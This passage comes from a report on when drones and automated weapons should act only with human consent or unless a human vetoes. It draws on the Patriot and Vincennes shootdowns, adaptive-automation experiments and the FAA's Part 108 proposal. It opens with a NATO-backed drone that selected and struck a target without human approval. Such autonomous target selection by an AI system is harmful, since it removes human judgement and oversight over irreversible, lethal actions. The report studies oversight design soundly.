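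A Swedish drone went further in a test reported the same month. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone, relying on a map that a person had drawn, chose a target and bombed it. A person who draws a map can limit where the drone looks for targets, but has not approved the target it finds. In the directive's terms, a weapon that selects its own target is autonomous, and it is also operator-supervised if somebody can stop the attack in time. One successful test strike shows that the drone can select and hit a target, but not how often it would choose wrongly among civilians, decoys and friendly vehicles.

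Drones that intercept other drones are meant to hit targets that carry no people, and an interceptor that defends an occupied base could qualify for the directive's exemption if an operator supervises it. The simulated coastal defence described earlier used consent instead. Under either rule, the main danger is that the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a legitimate target, as happened with Patriot. Calling off the attack may be easier than with a missile, because a slow interceptor could break away and circle while somebody checks the target.

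### Irreversible harm, legal judgement and responsibility

The basic argument for requiring consent is that death is irreversible. The expected-value model supports this argument, because when H is large enough, it is better to withhold fire if nobody answers. But requiring consent prevents a wrong shot only if the person refuses it, and people have approved shots that were terrible mistakes.

In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing*, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different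 times. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received data on the Navy aircraft.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, supports requiring human consent, although he once gave it mistakenly. In 2009 he authorized his soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions, but that it should not make the decision in close ground combat. Working out whether a child by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb requires judgement about intent and context.

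Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as high altitude or the open ocean. The Patriot cases show that airspace is not always such a place. The Tornado was flying a published route home, but the battery lacked the information that would have made this obvious.

The need for legal judgement is a stronger argument for involving people in strike decisions than for consulting them at the last moment. Summers says that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose support is needed to end the war. Nobody can settle such questions during a 10-second countdown, whether the weapon requires approval or only allows a veto, so people have to settle them earlier or the weapon has to wait.

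The US government has used similar reasoning to resist a general requirement for direct human control. A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who presses an approval button by reflex exercises little or no judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation, for example by deciding in advance which targets a weapon may attack, and where (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The Tornado shootdown shows a risk of this approach, because Patriot's classification criteria, which were set in advance, were too broad for Iraq.

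Consent also appears to make clear who is responsible. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. But an approval step can direct blame towards the person at the end of a long chain of design choices. *Machine Failing* points out that the official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Hawley's work on Patriot similarly traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. A record of who pressed the button helps investigators, but they also need to know what the screen showed and what the operator could have checked.

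### Attacks that leave no time to ask

Supporters of supervised management by exception point to attacks that would overwhelm a person. Hawley is one of them, although he has criticised Patriot. He thinks defence against many ballistic missiles clearly needs a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail.

Suppose that 20 missiles appear at once, the defence must commit to each interception within 60 seconds, and an operator needs eight seconds per decision. Under consent, the operator can approve seven interceptions, and the other 13 missiles get through. Under exception, the system engages every missile that the operator does not veto. If one of the 20 tracks is actually a friendly aircraft and the operator checks seven at random, there is a 35% chance that the operator checks that one.

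The operator could instead approve the whole group with one decision. The directive allows this for semi-autonomous weapons, since an operator may select a specific target group. This would eliminate the queue, but the operator would approve the friendly aircraft as a target along with the missiles unless somebody had already noticed it.

The 2003 war offers only limited support for the saturation argument. Patriot's nine interceptions show that a largely automatic defence can work against real missiles, but they were spread over a month. The Defense Science Board concluded that the operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war that took place. It recommended more operator control, but expected future conflicts to involve missiles and aircraft at once. That combination is the hardest for either rule, because the operator has the least time to check when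 a friendly aircraft is most likely to be among the threats.

### Whether a few seconds amount to control

Critics of supervised exception object that a person with only a few seconds to veto has control in name only. Hawley's experience supports them. He writes that military officials have claimed to meet the requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

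The same objection applies to consent, since a person with five seconds to press Approve has no more time to think than one with five seconds to press Stop.

More time would not always solve the problem. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, much longer than most of the veto windows in the simulator experiments, but no good way to discover that the symbol was false. As in the simulated strike mission, the best evidence against firing was outside the weapon's own proposal. A shorter veto window might have been enough if the screen had shown the second Tornado and the approved route home.

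A short veto period can give an operator real control when the operator already knows something the software does not. An officer who has just cleared a helicopter to take off can stop a defensive gun from firing at it within seconds, but could not identify an unknown aircraft in that time. A test of a short veto period should therefore include engagements against friendly aircraft and false tracks, and measure how many of these engagements the crew stops with the information available in the field.

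People exercise much of their control over an automatic defence before any countdown starts. Summers notes that automated air defences work within narrow limits that people choose in advance. Someone decides when to switch on automatic mode, which area it covers and what counts as a threat. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement once it was on.

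*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. It therefore recommends certification before the military awards a contract. Patriot is a partial exception, since the Army added an explicit consent step about two decades after the system entered service, though only after three people had died.

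## Choosing a rule for each type of decision

In a single flight, a UAV may have to avoid another aircraft, change its route, move its camera and request permission to release a weapon. These decisions differ too much for one approval rule to suit them all, so a designer has to choose a rule for each.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a widely used procedure for such choices in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The designer splits a task into the four stages described earlier, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The primary criteria for judging a level are its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the level does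 badly on either set, the designer tries another. Parasuraman and colleagues accept highly automated decisions when the risk is low, or when a person would have no time to respond.

### Six questions to ask about an action

For an approval rule, the designer needs to know:

- how much harm a wrong action does;
- how much harm a late action does;
- whether anyone can reverse the action;
- how often the machine is right;
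- what the operator knows that the machine does not;
- whether the UAV has a safe holding action.

In the earlier break-even formula, p = H/(H+B), H is the harm from a wrong action, B is the loss from a missed one, and p is the machine's reliability. The answers to the other questions can change these values or add a third option.

Being able to reverse a decision lowers H only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong detour does 10 units of harm if the UAV flies all of it, but only 2 if the operator turns the UAV back early. If operators catch 80% of wrong detours early, the average harm falls to 3.6 units. With B = 1, the software then needs to be right 78% of the time, instead of 91%, to justify acting without an answer.

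A holding action gives the operator time to review a proposal. With p = 0.95 and H = 10, acting without review causes an average of 0.5 units of harm per proposal. A UAV that circles until the operator gives a correct answer avoids that harm, so circling is better if the extra fuel use and delay together cause less than 0.5 units of harm.

The operator's knowledge is harder to put into numbers. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) give an example from DroneResponse, a system they are developing with emergency crews. A UAV finds someone in a river and has to decide whether another UAV should deliver a flotation device. The software compares the delivery time with the rescue boat's expected arrival time. A person watching the video may also see that the victim is unconscious, is under branches that would block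 the delivery, or is already safe on a rock.

Knowledge like this is a reason to use management by consent if the operator has time to apply it. If not, the operator should enter it beforehand. In the opening example, the friendly radar would not have triggered a detour if it had been marked on the map before take-off.

### Suggested rules for six decisions

The table applies these questions to six common decisions. "Direct" evidence means people or aircraft have done much the same task under the suggested rule, in service or in an experiment. "Argument" means the entry follows from the six questions.

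| Decision | Suggested rule | Default action | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | exception | fly the advisory | a collision is seconds away, and a needless manoeuvre usually does little harm | direct, but mostly from crewed aircraft |
| Rerouting around a threat | exception, if the detour stays within agreed limits | start the detour at the last safe moment | delay can cost the aircraft, and the operator can reverse a detour | argument |
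| Sensor retasking | exception | move the sensor, then return it to its earlier task | a wrong move usually costs little | argument, with indirect support from picture-checking experiments |
| Reassigning tasks among aircraft | consent | keep the current assignments | one change can affect several aircraft, and there is usually time to check | argument |
| Return to base on low battery or a lost link | exception | return, unless the operator has set another action | waiting uses the energy needed to get home, and nobody can approve over a dead link | argument and design practice |
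| Weapon release | consent | hold fire and keep watching the target | nobody can reverse a wrong strike | argument; the one direct comparison found equal accuracy |

The collision-avoidance entry has the strongest evidence, because Auto GCAS and Airbus's autopilot function both act without waiting for approval. But NASA's one-click test suggests that management by consent can also work if the link is fast and the pilot is free. The case for management by exception is strongest when the link is slow or the pilot is controlling several aircraft.

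Lin's students were about equally accurate under both rules for weapon release, so the reason to require consent is the harm of a wrong strike, not evidence that consent improves judgment. Requiring consent also assumes that holding fire is safe. In a mass missile attack, delay may lead to more deaths than an occasional wrong shot, especially if commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of the area. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction in its exemptions for defensive weapons.

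Sensor retasking needs the operator's consent if the camera is being used to protect someone. An operator can turn a camera back towards a patrol within seconds, but cannot recover the footage missed while it was pointing elsewhere. The picture-checking experiments didn't test retasking, because their participants judged images that the software had already collected.

The decision to return to base shows why a default action has to fit the mission. In DroneResponse, a UAV with a low battery first raises an alert and later starts flying home, but a human can forbid the return if the UAV is doing something critical. For rescues of people who have fallen from ships, discussions with the US Navy led to the opposite default. If a UAV has found the victim and no other UAV or rescue crew is near, the software switches off the automatic return. When its battery runs out, the UAV lands in the water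 and acts as a beacon. A human can switch the return back on.

Once the link fails, the operator can no longer influence what a UAV does, so the control station should show beforehand what each UAV will do on its own.

### Designs that combine the two rules

#### Approval in advance, within limits

An operator can approve a class of actions before the flight instead of judging each one as it comes up. For detours, the limits might be a delay of no more than two minutes, no flight over the town, and no skipped photographs. The software checks each new route against these limits. If a route meets them all, the software flies it and tells the operator, who can still reverse the decision. If a route breaks any limit, the software asks the operator for consent first.

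In DroneResponse, a permission determines whether a UAV can start tracking a possible victim without confirmation or has to ask first. People can change permissions during the mission. For example, they might withdraw this one in weather that the image-recognition software wasn't trained for.

The program that checks the limits should be separate from the one that proposes the action, because if a planner's model of the situation is wrong, its assessment of the plan's safety may be wrong too. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system built this way. Learned models suggest actions, and a separate rules engine blocks any that break a hard limit, whatever their other merits. People set the limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. The approach resembles an older safety design called Simplex, in which a simple, verified controller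 takes over when a more capable but unverified one approaches the limits of safe operation.

Advance approval can reduce the number of requests an operator has to answer. In the earlier queueing model, an operator who received one request every 12.5 seconds and needed 10 seconds for each answered only 45% within 30 seconds. If limits agreed in advance cover four in five requests, the operator receives one every 62.5 seconds and answers 92% in time. However, the remaining requests are likely to be the difficult ones, and if they take 20 seconds each, the operator answers only 64% in time.

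This approach may not be enough for very large teams. Grosvenor and colleagues report coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft. If each aircraft needed approval for one consequential action an hour, a single supervisor would receive a request every 18 seconds on average.

The limits can also be wrong, as Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles were in 2003. Unlike a mistaken approval of a single action, a mistaken limit affects every action it covers until somebody corrects it. Advance approvals should therefore have an expiry time and a defined area, and the operator should be able to see which ones are active.

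#### Going as far as the last reversible step

A UAV can start acting while it waits for a person's decision, as long as it takes only actions that can be undone. In one DroneResponse design, a UAV that detects a possible victim starts tracking at once and asks a person to confirm the sighting. If the person rejects it, the UAV goes back to searching, having lost only a little time.

Delivering the flotation device could work the same way. If the flight to the victim takes 60 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to check the video, asking for consent before setting off delays delivery to 80 seconds. A UAV that sets off immediately and asks on the way can deliver after 60 seconds, and the operator still has to consent to the drop.

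The preparatory steps have to be harmless in themselves. Flying towards a target may reveal the UAV, or take it away from a search area where somebody needs help. The final step also needs its own command, which it did not have after Patriot's "ready" order in 2003. An operator may find it harder to refuse the final step once the aircraft is in position and everything else is done, though none of the experiments described here measured this effect.

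#### A timeout that aborts

Consent with an "abort" timeout suits proposals that go out of date while the UAV's current course stays safe. For example, a request to photograph a moving vehicle could disappear when the vehicle moves out of the camera's range.

When a strike request expires, the software should abort the strike and send the UAV to its next task, so that it doesn't keep circling as in the MIT experiment. The software should also limit repeat requests. If it withdraws a proposal after 20 seconds and immediately makes the same one again, the operator gets repeated alerts and may learn to ignore them. Before asking again, it could wait until the situation has changed enough to make a different answer likely.

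### The cost of mixing levels

A control station that followed the table would use different rules for different tasks, and the operator would have to remember which rule applied to each. Experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggest that this has a drawback.

The laboratory used a simulation called ALOA. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the simulation's separate levels of automation for assigning tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarize the experiments that followed in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*.

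The first compared three levels of automation for a routing task, with one or three UAVs. Participants took longer when automation was high, because they spent time checking an aid that was sometimes wrong. Checking may have been right, but it means a designer can't assume more automation will leave the operator with more time.

In the next experiment, when requests for new images arrived, participants first divided them among the UAVs and then changed the UAVs' routes to match. Each task had a low level of automation, at which participants made more of the selections by hand, and a high level, at which the software did many of the steps. Participants completed both tasks faster when the levels matched than when one was high and the other low.

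Participants in that experiment reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated it with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Matching levels again improved performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun see this as further evidence of mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. For example, an operator who has just watched the software finish an assignment might wait for it to finish the route too, not realizing that the route must be entered manually.

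The repeat experiment also found signs of complacency. At the high level, participants missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. At the low level, their performance depended less on the aid's reliability. Setting every task to a high level would avoid mixed levels but could make rare errors harder to catch.

These experiments varied how many steps the software did rather than switching between consent and exception. Ruff and Calhoun also give no effect sizes, so the added time could be a second per task or much more. But mode errors seem at least as likely with approval rules, because two requests can look identical and have opposite defaults.

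The mixed-level results support keeping closely linked decisions under one rule. If a reassignment requires new routes, the operator should approve the assignments and routes together, even though a detour around a sudden threat is managed by exception. The two kinds of route change should also look different on the screen, and each message should state what will happen if the operator does not respond. Nobody has yet shown how much such wording would reduce mode errors.

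### Changing the level during a mission

The best level of automation may also change as the operator becomes busier. Under adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself, for example by taking over more of a task when the operator's performance drops. The laboratory tested this on image analysis.

In the first test, the level of automation depended on how well participants did on five types of task. They performed better on images and some other tasks than when the level stayed fixed, and they preferred the adaptive version. However, the level went up more often than it came down. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people tended to perform better with high automation, and that this made it harder to meet the system's conditions for lowering the level.

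The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. This kept participants at lower levels, and they were still faster and more accurate on images than with a fixed level.

These results could mean that the system helped people when they needed it, or simply that any change of level kept them alert. A third experiment, with 24 participants, was designed to separate the two explanations. The level changed according to performance in one group, and on a timetable in the other, at a frequency taken from an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

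Switching the level of automation helped compared with keeping it fixed, but there is no good evidence that the benefit came from basing the switches on performance. The third experiment was too small to show that switching by performance and switching on a timetable are equally good, and the performance-based group also had significantly more changes of level. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a follow-up in which each person on the timetable gets the same changes as a partner whose level follows performance.

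Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, tested whether the system should give more weight to high-priority tasks when it decides to change the level of automation. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the weighted version were significantly less surprised by the automation's actions. Reducing surprise could be useful even if performance doesn't improve, since surprise can be a sign that an operator has lost track of the current mode.

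Another option is to let the operator choose the level. In one comparison, participants who did so were slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer over each image. Their choices were also strongly related to personality. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, which required a response only to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted ones chose a middle level that required their consent. An operator's personality is a poor reason for a UAV to act without approval, so a designer who offers this choice should restrict it to decisions for which either rule is acceptable.

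Automatic switching needs a similar restriction. In the earlier model, a heavier workload strengthens the case for whichever rule was already better. A system could therefore switch detours from consent to exception when the operator is busy, but it should never do this for weapon release. The system also needs to announce the switch clearly, because it happens when the operator has the least attention to spare.

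### Civil rules for one person and several drones

Civil regulators face the same question when one person supervises a fleet of delivery or inspection drones. Under Part 107, the current US rule for small commercial drones, one person may not fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody on the ground needs to see the aircraft.

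The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a "flight coordinator" who would oversee the drones directly and step in if necessary for safety. The drones would automatically detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft. This is close to management by exception, although the fact sheet sets no minimum time for the coordinator to step in. Coordinators would not need an FAA pilot certificate. The FAA justifies this in the proposal's preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), by noting that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight.

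Under the proposal, the FAA would assess case by case any plan to fly several drones, rather than set a single number of drones per person. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, says that no coordinator could have more drones than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, adds that manufacturers would have to publish a ratio of drones to coordinators in their operating instructions. It also lists limits on the number of aircraft under each type of permit, such as 100 for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveys, but these apply to the whole operation, not to each coordinator.

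Emergencies could matter more than normal conditions in deciding how many drones one coordinator can supervise. A coordinator may easily watch 20 drones on quiet routes, but if a storm forces all 20 to divert and each decision takes eight seconds, the last drone waits 160 seconds. A manufacturer would need to test that situation before publishing a ratio of drones to coordinators, or give the drones a safe default that doesn't depend on the coordinator.

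Many operators objected to how little control coordinators would have. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones directly. Commenters argued that this would remove human intervention as a safeguard and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. NASA's response-time data partly support the FAA's approach, since pilots took much longer to enter a manoeuvre by hand than to accept one. But a coordinator with only preset commands may have no good option in an emergency that the designers did not foresee.

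Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, 16 months after the proposal. On 3 December, the rule was still under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had received it on 10 July. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the content of the final version was not public when the review began. Its provisions on coordinators and fleet sizes could therefore differ from the 2025 proposal.

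Ryan also notes that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A company designing a control station before the final rule appears would be wise to make it easy to change the number of drones per coordinator, the veto windows and the default actions.
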